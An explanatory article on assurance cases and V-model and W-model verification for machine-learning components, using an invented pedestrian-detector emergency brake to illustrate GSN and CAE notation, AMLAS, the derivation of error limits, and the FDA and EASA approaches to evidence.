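# Assurance cases and V-model verification for machine-learning components

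## What an assurance case is, and what machine learning changes

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a stated use and environment. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, mostly because regulators would not let them operate without one. More recently, engineers have applied assurance cases to machine-learning (ML) components, which are parts of a system, such as the image recognition in a car, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of rules written by a programmer. The case must show that the component's errors are rare enough, and its developers' uncertainty about those errors small enough, for its intended use. The intended use is the task, users, conditions and limits for which the developers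 offer the component.

Much of the evidence in an assurance case for conventional software comes from the V-model, a development scheme that pairs each level of specification with a test. ML components fit some parts of this scheme well and others badly.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that someone has to accept or reject. Evidence is the set of facts that the case rests on, such as test reports, inspection records and proofs. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim, and newcomers tend to leave it out. Test reports alone are not an assurance case, because nobody has stated what they are meant to prove or why they would prove it.

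Take an invented example. A carmaker fits a car with automatic emergency braking. A camera watches the road, and a neural network (a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights) marks the pedestrians in each image. If a pedestrian is in the car's path, the car brakes. A very small assurance case for this detector has five nodes:

1. Claim: on city streets by day, the detector misses pedestrians in the car's path no more often than the error limit allows. (The error limit is the highest rate of harmful error that the intended use permits.)
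2. Claim: on the test images, the detector's rate of misses is below that limit.
3. Claim: the test images resemble what the camera will see on city streets by day.
4. Evidence for the low rate of misses: the test report.
5. Evidence for the resemblance: a comparison of the test images with a survey of city traffic.

The argument connects the evidence to the top claim. If the detector rarely misses pedestrians in the test images, and the test images resemble the streets, it will rarely miss pedestrians in the streets. Without the claim about resemblance, a perfect score on ten thousand photographs of one sunny car park would support the top claim just as well.

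Even with all five nodes, the reasoning has gaps. It does not establish that the network in the car is the one the engineers tested, and engineers often shrink a network to fit a car's processor. It also does not rule out a lucky result on too few images. Writing the steps down lets a reviewer find these gaps but does not fill them.

### Two notations

Researchers at the University of York began to develop the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), now a standard diagram language for assurance cases, in the early 1990s. Its reference document is the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), which defines six core elements. The main alternative is Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE), the work of the British safety consultancy Adelard. The two sets of terms line up roughly like this:

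| Role | GSN | CAE | In the pedestrian example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to accept | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | "Misses stay below the error limit" |
| Reasoning step | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | "Argue from a representative sample" |
| Pointer to facts | Solution (circle) | Evidence | The test report |
| Scope and definitions | Context | Text inside the claim | What counts as "city streets by day" |
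| Statement taken as true without support | Assumption (oval with an A) | Claim without support | "The lens is clean" |
| Reason for a claim or step | Justification (oval with a J) | Side claim or narrative | Why misses matter more than false alarms |

GSN has two kinds of link. An arrow with a solid head runs from a goal to whatever supports it, and an arrow with a hollow head runs from a goal or strategy to its context, assumptions or justifications. The links may not form a loop, since a goal could then support itself. Context and assumptions also apply to everything beneath the element they are attached to, while a justification applies only to that element. A small hollow diamond under a goal marks a line of argument that its author has not yet developed.

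Assumptions deserve suspicion because a whole argument can depend on one. An example in the GSN standard is a strategy that argues for safety from the elimination of all hazards, with an attached assumption that the list of credible hazards is complete. A reviewer could fairly ask why this is not a goal with its own evidence, and much of reviewing consists of asking such questions. The standard warns that using GSN does not make an argument true, and its third version added symbols for recording challenges to an argument alongside it.

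CAE asks for less machinery. In Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, the firm's own description, the argument node is optional, and an author may link a claim straight to its support where readers will find the reasoning obvious. That freedom makes it easy to skip the hard step. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *TIGARS*, a collection of technical notes on autonomous road vehicles, therefore use a fixed set of five argument fragments, which earlier researchers found by studying real safety cases:

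- Decomposition splits a claim into parts, as when a claim about all pedestrians becomes one about adults and one about children.
- Substitution swaps the object of a claim for an equivalent object.
- Concretion makes a vague term precise, so that "rarely" becomes a rate.
- Calculation or proof derives a value in the claim.
- Evidence incorporation attaches the facts.

Each fragment comes with a side claim that justifies the step. If the carmaker substitutes the laboratory network for the smaller copy in the car, the side claim is that the two give the same answers, which is one of the gaps in the five-node example. The choice of notation probably matters less than writing down the side claims. Bloomfield and colleagues leave them out of their own outlines for brevity, but say a real case would need them in detail.

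### Where safety cases came from

Sujan, Habli and colleagues reviewed six British industries in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (2016) and found that accidents had driven much of the legislation. A fire at the Windscale nuclear site in 1957 led to a licensing law in 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965. The nuclear industry became the first in the country to adopt safety cases. Wilkinson traces the same history in the chemical industry in *Safety Cases* (2002), starting with the 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 people on the site. A European directive followed the 1976 Seveso disaster in Italy, and British rules of 1984 obliged manufacturers to write safety reports.

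The best-known turning point for safety cases was the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. The first of the 106 recommendations from Lord Cullen's inquiry was that operators should have to submit a safety case for every installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Regulations requiring this followed in 1992. Railways came next in 1994, after two fatal accidents and during privatisation, and the Ministry of Defence made safety cases an essential part of buying equipment in 1996. Carmakers encounter safety cases through ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of vehicle electronics, and suppliers of health software to the English health service must submit a clinical safety case.

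Accidents explain when safety cases were introduced better than they explain the form safety cases take. Wilkinson, who worked as an offshore-safety official in Australia, contrasts prescriptive rules, which specify the solution, with goal-setting rules, which specify the result. British regulations of 1965 were prescriptive. They forbade anyone to use a power press after setting its tools until an appointed person had tested every safety device. The Factories Act of 1961 set a goal when it required secure fencing around dangerous machinery but left the design of the fence to the factory. Safety cases extend the goal-setting approach. The operator explains how it will control the risks, and the regulator challenges the explanation. Once the regulator accepts it, the operator commits an offence if it works in any other way.

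This suits technology for which nobody yet knows what to prescribe. Bloomfield and colleagues give much the same reason for using assurance cases on ML components, which is that developers had no validated standards to rely on. Regulators of driverless cars have since taken a similar approach. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as built around a safety case. According to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the drafts rely more on the safety case, the maker's safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

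None of this proves that safety cases are necessary. Sujan and colleagues point out that aircraft certification does not require them, and few industries have lower accident rates than aviation. Having a safety case does not guarantee safety either. The review that followed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft in 2006 severely criticised how engineers had built and assessed its safety case.

### The V-model

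In the V-model, engineers work out requirements down the left arm of the V and test against them up the right. For the emergency brake, the top requirement applies to the whole vehicle, which must stop or slow in time for a pedestrian in its path. Engineers use it to derive a requirement on the braking system, such as reaching full pressure within a fixed time after a command. From that they derive requirements on the controller and its software, then a design for each software module. The code is at the bottom of the V.

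On the way back up the V, a programmer tests each module against its design. Engineers then join the modules and test the controller, run the braking system on a rig, and finally drive a car at a dummy on a test track. Each test checks the work against the specification at the same level of the V. Engineers must test more rigorously and produce more evidence when a hazard could cause worse injuries, the dangerous situation is more likely, or a driver could do less about it.

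Traceability connects the two arms of the V by recording links from every requirement down to the code that implements it and across to the test that checks it. Engineers can use these links to find requirements that no test covers, or code that implements no requirement and may do something nobody asked for. Structural code coverage supplements this by measuring what share of the program's statements or branches the tests have run. Since the tests come from the requirements, a line that no test reaches means that a test or a requirement is missing, or that the line should not be there.

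Verification checks whether the product meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is right for the use. Suppose the specification for the detector covers only people who stand or walk. If the detector finds all of them, it passes verification. But if the car drives past a school and a hospital, where some people crouch and others use wheelchairs, the detector should fail validation because its specification leaves those people out.

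"Validation" means different things in machine learning and software engineering. In *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, a survey of methods for producing assurance evidence, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019) note that ML developers use the word for the repeated checks they make on a model during training to tune it. In software engineering, it means an independent assessment of whether a system serves its users. A good score on a "validation set" is therefore not validation in the engineering sense, and it is not strong verification either, because the developers used the same set to tune the model.

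### What a learned component breaks

At the bottom of the V, where a programmer would turn a design into code, an ML team follows four stages described by Ashmore and colleagues. The team gathers and labels data, trains a model by adjusting its weights until a chosen measure of error is small, verifies the model on data kept apart from training, and deploys it in a system. If verification gives poor results, the team collects more data or changes the training, so the work is iterative and experimental. The European aviation regulator has redrawn the V as a W-shaped process to include these steps, and the University of York's AMLAS method arranges them into an assurance case.

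The first difficulty is the specification, because nobody can fully define what a pedestrian looks like. Engineers can state some properties that any pedestrian must have, such as being less than about nine feet tall, and some changes that should make no difference, such as a slight tilt of the image, but these never add up to a definition. Ashmore and colleagues observe that the training data in effect encode the requirements. This makes omissions harder to notice. A careful reader may see that a requirements document leaves out wheelchair users, but to find the same gap in a hundred thousand training images, someone has to think of checking for it.

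Traceability fails further down. The program that runs a neural network is short and generic. It multiplies and adds numbers, and much the same program could be used to sort fruit. The weights make it a pedestrian detector, and no engineer can point to the ones that implement "detect a child stepping out from behind a parked van". A change to the training data may shift all of them at once. The team can and should still trace a model to its data, training settings and software versions, but this record doesn't show which requirement any part of the model serves.

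Code coverage loses most of its meaning for the same reason. Consider a toy detector that computes a score from two measurements of an image,

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

and reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero. Two test inputs, one on each side of zero, run every line and take both branches. Coverage is complete, and it would be just as complete if w₁, w₂ and b had come from a data set with half the labels wrong. In hand-written code the branches mark the places where a programmer decided to treat cases differently, so visiting all of them is informative. A real network may have millions of weights, and its program has hardly more branches than the toy.

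A learned component also always has some remaining error. When conventional software fails a test, a programmer finds the fault, repairs it and reruns the tests until they all pass. A detector that misses a few dozen pedestrians out of ten thousand may have no such fault, and retraining it on those few dozen can make it miss others that it used to find. The requirement therefore has to be stated as a rate, and the rest of the system has to cope with the errors that the rate allows. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend designs that limit the trust placed in the learned part, for instance by adding a simpler monitor that detects when the system is close to an unsafe state. They also warn against assuming that the parts will fail independently.

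Some of these difficulties come from the task of interpreting images of an open street, not from machine learning. A team that wrote a pedestrian detector by hand would still have no complete definition of a pedestrian and would still miss some pedestrians. Learning does cause the lost traceability and the uninformative coverage. However, a network trained to reproduce an existing table of brake pressures has a complete specification in that table, and engineers can check the network against every entry. Bloomfield and colleagues draw a similar line between vision components, which may be impossible to verify against the properties that matter for a vehicle's safety, and components that plan a route or manoeuvre, for which engineers can at least in principle formulate properties to check. As of 2020, their overall verdict was that verification techniques for ML were not mature enough to support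 claims about a component's behaviour.

Much of the V also still applies. Ordinary software surrounds the model in the car, and ordinary libraries and scripts prepare its training data. Mistakes in any of this software can reduce the model's accuracy. The usual reviews and analysis tools apply to it, although Bloomfield and colleagues found shortcomings in the tools for Python, the language used for much of the data preparation. The tests at the top of the right arm hardly change, since a track test with a dummy works the same way whatever is inside the detector.

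### Three sources of doubt

When engineers doubt a detector's output, the doubt can have three quite different origins, and what removes one may do nothing for another.

The first is variation in the world. At dusk, a crouching person and a sack of rubbish can produce the same image. Suppose that of 1,000 such images, alike in everything the camera recorded, 30 show a person and 970 show a sack. A detector that labels them all "sack" will miss 30 people, and one that labels them all "person" will trigger braking for 970 sacks. More training can't solve this, because the images don't contain the information needed to tell the two apart. A second sensor might provide it, so the variation is irreducible only for a given set of sensors.

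A different kind of uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the model. Training data are finite, and many different networks fit them equally well. Two networks that agree on every training image may disagree about a person in a carnival costume, and the developers do not know beforehand which network training will produce. More data, more tests or a comparison of several networks can reduce this uncertainty.

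Better sensors and more data don't fix gaps in the specification. For example, it may leave unclear whether a rider on an electric scooter, or someone halfway out of a parked car, counts as a pedestrian. If nobody has decided, the people who label the images will decide case by case, and not always the same way. To fix this, someone with authority over the intended use has to decide and write the decision down.

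An error rate from a test set mixes the first two of these and can miss the third. If labellers follow the same incomplete definition for the training and test images, they will leave scooter riders unlabelled in both, and the test will not count an error when the detector ignores them. In the five-node case for the pedestrian detector, the test report would be accurate and the test images could match the survey of city traffic in every recorded respect, but the car would still not brake for a scooter rider.

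## From an intended use to a limit on error

The problem with the scooter rider starts when someone turns the intended use into requirements, before anyone trains or tests a network. AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, also starts at this point. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) combines a process for developers to follow with a set of argument patterns. Each pattern is a GSN argument with blanks, which the carmaker fills in with the name of its component, its reports and its results.

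### The six stages of AMLAS

Developers work through the stages as they develop the component, and go back when a later stage exposes a fault in an earlier one. Each stage ends with a completed pattern.

| Stage | What the developers do | Main claim in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | The component satisfies these requirements in the defined environment |
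| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements on the model | The model, as developed, satisfies the requirements from stage 1 |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | The data for development and verification are sufficient |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models, test them and choose one | The development of the model is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not seen, prove properties of it, or both | The model satisfies each measurable requirement |
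| 6. Deployment | Install the model in the system, test it there and monitor it | The component still satisfies the requirements from stage 1 |

The stage 2 pattern ends in a separate claim for each measurable requirement, and stage 5 supports those claims. The patterns for data and learning attach at the side, at points the diagrams mark with small black squares. They give reasons to trust the data and the training, but they don't show that the detector finds pedestrians.

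The top claim is that the component satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in the defined environment. Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, a forerunner of AMLAS, stress that this claim does not concern the model's performance directly, and that test results count only if they show that the model meets the safety requirements. The difference matters because some errors are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a network misreading a 40 mph sign. Reading it as 30 or as 70 counts as one error in either case, but reading it as 70 is much more likely to hurt someone.

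This top claim assumes that the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle identified the right requirements, and AMLAS states that assumption explicitly. The support for it belongs in the vehicle's safety case. A carmaker could therefore complete all six patterns properly for a detector whose requirements leave out scooter riders. In argument templates that Adelard wrote for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) treat the same step as a substitution that needs a side claim. To replace "the detector is safe" with "the detector meets these requirements", whoever writes the argument has to show that the requirements are well-defined, complete and valid.

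### Requirements for a pedestrian detector

Hawkins and colleagues follow one requirement through the first two stages. In stage 1, the component must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in their correct positions, when the car is 50 metres from the crossing. This requirement is not specific to neural networks, and a radar could also meet it. In stage 2, the requirement applies to the bounding boxes, the rectangles that the network draws around people. No box may be more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would hold the whole pedestrian.

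AMLAS then asks for at least two kinds of requirement. Performance requirements set values for measurable quantities, and robustness requirements concern inputs that differ somewhat from the training data, because of a flooded road, say, or a failing sensor. The examples for pedestrian detection are:

- Performance: the component must place the feature it is looking for "within 5 pixels of actual position" in each frame.
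- Performance: it must reach an accuracy of at least 0.93 when it has to "identify the presence of any person present in the defined area".
- Robustness: it must "perform as required in the defined range of lighting conditions" that the system meets in operation.
- Robustness: it must "identify a person irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera".

These are illustrations, and Hawkins and colleagues do not derive the 0.93. Taken literally, it would be a poor safety requirement. If a person is in the defined area in 5% of frames, a detector that never reports anybody is right in 95% of frames and passes. Hawkins and colleagues warn elsewhere in the guidance against relying on a single measure, and recommend weighing misses against false alarms. The more basic problem is that 0.93 has no visible connection to how often the car may hit someone.

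### Deriving the error limit

For the invented emergency brake, the connection takes one division. Call it an encounter when a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver has not reacted, so that only the detector can start the braking in time. Suppose this happens once in 10,000 hours of driving. Suppose also that the carmaker and the regulator will tolerate one unmitigated event, meaning an encounter in which the car fails to brake, in 10 million hours. Then

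rate of unmitigated events = rate of encounters × share of encounters missed,

and so

share missed ≤ (1 / 10,000,000) ÷ (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 1,000.

Under the top claim of the five-node case, the detector may miss at most one encounter in 1,000. This limit applies only to the detector in this car, with these drivers, on these roads. If the carmaker sells the same detector to a city taxi firm whose cars have an encounter every 1,000 hours, the limit tightens to one in 10,000.

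Drivers' behavior can also change the limit. AMLAS tells engineers to consider automation bias, the tendency of people to rely too much on a machine. If drivers trust the brake and look at the road less, encounters may double, which would tighten the detector's limit to one miss in 2,000. An estimate of encounters from cars without the system would not include this effect.

Other parts of the car can loosen the limit. If a radar catches half of the detector's misses, the detector could miss twice as often, provided the radar still catches half of them in situations where the camera struggles. Both might well fail in heavy rain. The example also gives the detector the whole allowance of one event in 10 million hours, but a real carmaker would have to divide it among all the parts that can fail, including brakes and wiring.

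False alarms need their own limit, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind. A limit of one in 1,000 is still only a requirement. Engineers need statistics to work out how many encounters a test must contain to justify believing that the detector meets it.

### Frames and encounters

ML developers usually measure errors per image, but a camera takes many images during an encounter. Converting the limit into a target for single frames therefore requires an assumption about how misses in different frames are related. Suppose that the detector gets ten frames of each pedestrian and that one detection is enough to trigger the brake. If misses were independent across frames, a detector that missed the pedestrian in half of all frames would miss all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, and a 50% miss rate per frame would be good enough.

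Frames of the same pedestrian are nothing like coin tosses, though. If the network fails to recognise a person in a long dark coat in one frame, the next frame, a fraction of a second later, shows the same person in the same coat. Compare two detectors:

| Detector | Misses per frame | Encounters missed | Against a limit of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses every pedestrian in half of the frames, at random | 50% | 0.098% | Just within it |
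| Misses 1% of pedestrians in every frame and never misses the rest | 1% | 1% | Ten times over |

The second detector scores fifty times better per frame, but a car using it hits ten times as many people. Suppose a detector misses pedestrian i in any one frame with probability qᵢ, independently of the other frames. The share of encounters missed is then the average of qᵢ¹⁰ over all pedestrians. This share is at least the tenth power of the average qᵢ, and the two are equal only if every pedestrian is equally hard to detect. Under this model, a calculation from the average miss rate per frame therefore gives the lowest share of missed encounters possible for that rate.

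The error rate also depends on how the car combines the frames. Braking on a single detection keeps misses low but multiplies false alarms. With a false alarm in 1% of frames, again independent, nearly 10% of ten-frame stretches would contain at least one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a more cautious rule for a self-driving car with a required accuracy of 80%, which the model cannot reach in every frame. The car treats a pedestrian as present if the majority of consecutive frames show one. In the invented example, with ten independent frames and an 80% chance of detection in each, the car would need six detections and would fail to get them for about 3.3% of pedestrians, 33 times the limit. Reducing that to one in 1,000 would require a detection rate of about 91% per frame, and even that figure assumes independence.

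In another of their examples, the system can ignore short gaps in detecting a pedestrian it has already found, since people do not vanish. This helps when someone walks behind a lamp post, but not with the person in the dark coat, whom the detector never found.

The same difficulty arises in a more detailed derivation for a stop-sign detector, which Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) give in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, an updated account of AMLAS. They start with how many signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which they suggest setting by comparison with a careful and competent human driver. Dividing this by the number of signs the car will pass over that distance gives the permissible chance of missing any one sign. The frame rate and the car's rule for combining frames determine how many frames have to be right, and the braking distance determines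 how early. They conclude that the detector must find any stop sign on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.

The steps are the right ones, but Paterson and colleagues give no figures for the early ones, so a reader can't check that 95% follows from them. The requirement can also be read in two ways. If the detector must find each sign in 95% of that sign's frames, it can't miss any sign entirely. But if the 95% applies to all frames of all signs together, it could miss one sign in twenty in every frame and still comply. Paterson and colleagues then make this worse by translating the requirement into a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a standard score for object detectors that combines misses, false alarms and position errors into one number. They do say that developers must then show that a model with this score meets the original requirements,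 and that how to define precise metrics for safety is an open question.

Counting whole encounters avoids the problem with frames, but an average over encounters can still hide a higher miss rate for some pedestrians. Suppose 5% of encounters happen at dusk and the detector misses 1% of those, but only 0.05% of the others. Its overall miss rate is just under 0.1%, which meets the limit, yet it is twenty times as likely to miss a pedestrian at dusk as at other times. Robustness requirements should rule this out. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues require the same minimum score across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, damage to the sign and partial covering. Deciding whether a detector must meet the limit in each condition or only on average is part of defining its intended use, and should happen before anyone sees the results.

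### How low is low enough

AMLAS takes the tolerated risk as an input that regulators or experts in the field must supply. Hawkins and colleagues say it can come from an existing system, existing standards, or the views of people who know the setting well.

The result of a comparison with an existing system depends on which system is chosen. A car with an emergency brake whose detector misses one encounter in ten is a great improvement on the same car with no emergency brake, because it brakes in nine cases where the other would have carried on. Unless false alarms and less attentive drivers cancelled the gain, the detector would pass, even though it misses a hundred times as many encounters as the invented example allows. A careful and competent driver is a much stricter comparator, but using it requires knowing how often such drivers overlook a pedestrian.

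People also differ in how often they make errors. Hawkins and colleagues reproduce results from a study in which a model and eight specialists sorted the same cases of retinal disease by urgency. The model classed an urgent case as routine 13 times, and one specialist did so 20 times. Whether the model is "as good as a doctor" therefore depends partly on which doctor, and the guidance notes that there may be no single comparator where human performance varies a lot.

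An absolute target, like one event in 10 million hours, stays the same even when the comparator is bad. It also shows how many events the carmaker is asking people to accept. A million cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would have 40,000 encounters and 40 unmitigated events a year. Someone has to be willing to say that 40 is tolerable. However, the target has no authority unless a standard or a regulator provides it, and an error in the estimated rate of encounters directly affects the limit.

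Picardi and colleagues use a third criterion, from British safety law, that the risk of harm should be as low as reasonably practicable. Developers must keep reducing a risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If a better camera cost £20 per car and halved the misses, fitting it to the fleet of a million cars would cost £20 million and prevent 20 events a year, or 200 over a ten-year life, at £100,000 each. Few people would call this disproportionate when the event is a car driving into a pedestrian without braking, so the carmaker would have to fit the camera even though the detector already met the limit of one in 1,000. This criterion can't produce a limit alone, so British practice usually combines it with an upper bound on risk.

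Hawkins and colleagues observe that people have been content to let qualified drivers and doctors interpret loose standards of acceptable risk as they work, and to hold them accountable. A neural network can't interpret such standards, so its developers and the experts they consult have to turn them into numbers at the design stage, for situations they may not have imagined very well.

### How much evidence: the FDA's approach

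An error limit sets how often a component may fail, but not how much evidence its developers need. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses the need for evidence in a draft guidance document, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), for drug companies that use AI to produce information about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The guidance defines credibility as trust, established by collecting evidence, in a model's performance for a particular context of use. The context of use is the model's specific role and scope in answering a question, so it is similar to the intended use of an ML component.

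The draft has seven steps. The company states the question that the model will help to answer, defines the context of use and assesses the model's risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results and any departures from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that context. The risk assessment controls the later steps. pharmaphorum's *Regulating the invisible hand* summarises the risk as depending on the possible consequences of the model failing and how much the model contributes to the final decision.

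Suppose a factory uses a model to help select the conditions for making an injectable drug. If the laboratory tests every batch before release, the tests will probably reveal a bad choice of conditions, so the model has a modest influence on what reaches patients. If the factory drops the tests and relies on the model alone to release batches, the model's influence is as large as it can be, even though the model and the possible harm are the same. Under the FDA draft, oversight, the strictness of the assessment, the performance the model must reach and the amount of documentation should all be in proportion to the risk, so the company should do more in the second case.

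The pedestrian detector would rank high on both counts, since it starts the braking by itself and a miss can kill someone. The same network would rank low if it only picked out video clips for engineers to watch. Influence plays a part here similar to that of the radar and the attentive driver in deriving the limit. But the FDA's scheme gives a level of scrutiny, not an error rate, and neither of its two factors covers how often the situation arises. The draft took its main concepts from ASME V&V40, an engineering standard written with physics-based models of medical devices in mind. A carmaker could sensibly use the derivation to set the limit and the FDA's scheme to decide how hard to look for violations of it.

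Companies cannot yet treat the framework as settled. The FDA lists the document as a draft and "not for implementation", and a vendor's guide, IntuitionLabs' *FDA AI Credibility Framework* (2026), still described it as a nonbinding draft after an update on 18 October 2026. The central ideas seem likely to survive, because the FDA and the European Medicines Agency agreed in January 2026 on ten principles for AI in drug development that include a clear context of use and risk-based assessment of performance, according to EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*. The timing is harder to predict. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that turnover among senior officials had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain, but FDA (2026) still called a regulatory framework a key priority in November.

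### Tasks that resist specification

This arithmetic assumes that people can agree on what counts as a missed pedestrian. One objection to AMLAS is that some tasks can't be specified, which is why developers use machine learning for them. Hawkins and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They write that when a component takes over perception and decisions from a person, a "semantic gap" opens between what people implicitly want from its output and the explicit requirements that developers can write down. They consider it very hard to write even a credible set of concrete requirements for an open setting such as a street, let alone a complete one. They also admit that many developers like being able to leave the requirements implicit in the data.

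They reply that vagueness does the most damage with rare events, on which safety depends. A hundred thousand ordinary street scenes will contain few children running out from behind vans, so the data alone may barely specify what the component must do when one appears. Developers must therefore still write concrete requirements, but they can do this without defining a pedestrian, by specifying the permitted position error, the permitted share of missed encounters and the range of lighting. AMLAS also requires them to justify how they translated the vehicle's requirements into requirements for the component, and to return any they could not translate to the vehicle's engineers.

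Engineers then have to check the requirements, usually through expert review or simulation. In a simulation, they build a system that meets the requirements as written and watch what happens. For example, a simulated stop-sign detector could meet the 95% requirement by missing one sign in twenty completely. The car would drive through those signs, exposing the flaw in the wording before anyone had trained a network.

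The reply is more convincing for the numbers than for the concept of a pedestrian, because a limit on missed pedestrians still depends on whom the labellers count as pedestrians. Expert review and simulation will reveal that scooter riders were left out only if a reviewer thinks of them or someone has included one in the simulator.

Specifying the danger instead of the correct answer can help. Paterson and colleagues describe applying AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and drugs for patients with sepsis. Doctors disagree about the right dose, and the first two stages of AMLAS proved a significant challenge. Clinicians, ML developers and safety engineers worked together to define unsafe treatment scenarios and trace how the system's output could contribute to them. The carmaker could similarly require the car to brake for any solid object above a certain size in its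 path. That would cover scooter riders, wheelchair users and people in carnival costume without defining any of them, but it would probably cause more false alarms. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, have also applied AMLAS, and they too emphasised the importance of context and safety requirements.

Even a careful team can miss a hazard. Paterson and colleagues report on an AI system that supports the diagnosis of prostate cancer, to which its developers had applied AMLAS. Once the system was in use, a hazard emerged that nobody had identified during design. The system could correctly classify a sample as positive but mark too little of the tissue on the accompanying map. These cases would all have counted as successes under a requirement on classification accuracy.

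## Evidence from the development process

Once the carmaker has an error limit, it can build the detector. This work produces records such as reviewed requirements, labelling instructions, training curves and test reports. A good team would keep most of these anyway, but in an assurance case each record has to support a particular claim, and it is easy to overestimate what a record shows. For example, a training curve shows that the network's error fell during training, but it is not evidence of how well the network detects pedestrians outside the training images.

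The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a detailed scheme for such records. Aircraft makers' existing standards assume that engineers start from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) attributes the shortcomings of those standards for ML to the shift from requirements to data. EASA addresses these shortcomings with learning assurance, a set of planned activities that give confidence that the developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process, and that the model performs well enough, generalises to new inputs and is robust.

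### The W-shaped process

The W-shaped process joins two Vs. In the first, developers work from requirements through the data to the training of a model, then verify that model in the laboratory. In the second, they convert the model for the aircraft's hardware and verify what they have installed. The parts of the system that involve no learning still follow the ordinary V. EASA and Daedalean, a developer of vision systems for aircraft, devised the W-shaped process in a joint project and published their report in 2020. EASA sets out the full process in the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024).

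The concept paper consists largely of numbered objectives, and the applicant, meaning the company that wants approval, has to show that it has met them. EASA doesn't phrase the results as claims, but each step produces a record that could support one:

| Step | Main record | Claim the record could support |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Requirements on the component and its data, with an expert review | A component that met these requirements would be fit for its intended use |
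| Data management | History of the data from source to final set, and checks on their quality | The data suit the intended use, and the test data are separate from the rest |
| Learning management | Choice of model, training method, measures and acceptable values | The team decided what would count as success before it saw the results |
| Training | Training curves, settings and results on the validation set | The team could repeat the training and get a similar model |
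| Learning verification | Test report on the trained model | The model meets its requirements in the laboratory |
| Implementation | List of every conversion and optimisation, with permitted differences | The team has assessed every change made to the model after training |
| Verification of the deployed model | Second test report, and an analysis of differences between platforms | The converted model behaves like the one in the first report |
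| Integration | Results on the target hardware, with the real sensors | The component meets its requirements inside the system |
| Checks of data and learning | Review of the data sets, the operating conditions and the test coverage | The verification left nothing out |

AMLAS covers many of the same topics, but each of its stages ends in a piece of argument, whereas each step of the W ends with the applicant having met certain objectives. The W also covers hardware in more detail, because aircraft engineers already had strict standards for it.

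### From requirements to a trained model

One of the first records describes the component's operational design domain, the range of conditions in which it is meant to work. For the pedestrian detector, this would give ranges for daylight, rain, distance and camera properties such as blur from vibration. EASA has the applicant trace these ranges to the conditions in which the whole system operates, and the two may differ. For example, the carmaker could claim good detection only by day but sell a car that people also drive at night. The car would then need a way to recognise darkness, and something other than the detector to protect pedestrians after sunset.

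Vehicle and machine-learning experts then review the requirements. The record of their review shows that competent people checked the requirements, but it doesn't show that they considered scooter riders. Other requirements arise during development. For example, if labellers can't reliably mark people less than 40 pixels tall in an image, the data team may make 40 pixels the minimum. This could affect safety, because a small child 50 metres away may be shorter than that in the image. EASA calls requirements that arise this way "derived requirements" and obliges the applicant to pass them to the engineers who assess the safety of the whole system.

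The data steps produce one set for training the model, a validation set for comparing versions of it, and a third set reserved for the test. EASA wants every operation on the data to be reproducible. It also treats the data sets and the tools that transformed them as configuration items, so the team keeps numbered versions of them and controls changes. If someone finds a batch of wrong labels a year later, the team can use these records to work out which models it affected.

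Before training starts, the team must also record its choice of model, its measures of error and the performance it expects on each of the three sets. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether the team aimed for 0.1% or settled on it after seeing the results. EASA also asks for a mathematical bound on the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's error in development and its error in use. EASA concedes, however, that such bounds are often too loose to help for neural networks. The applicant must confirm that the model will not keep learning in service, because EASA does not yet accept systems that do.

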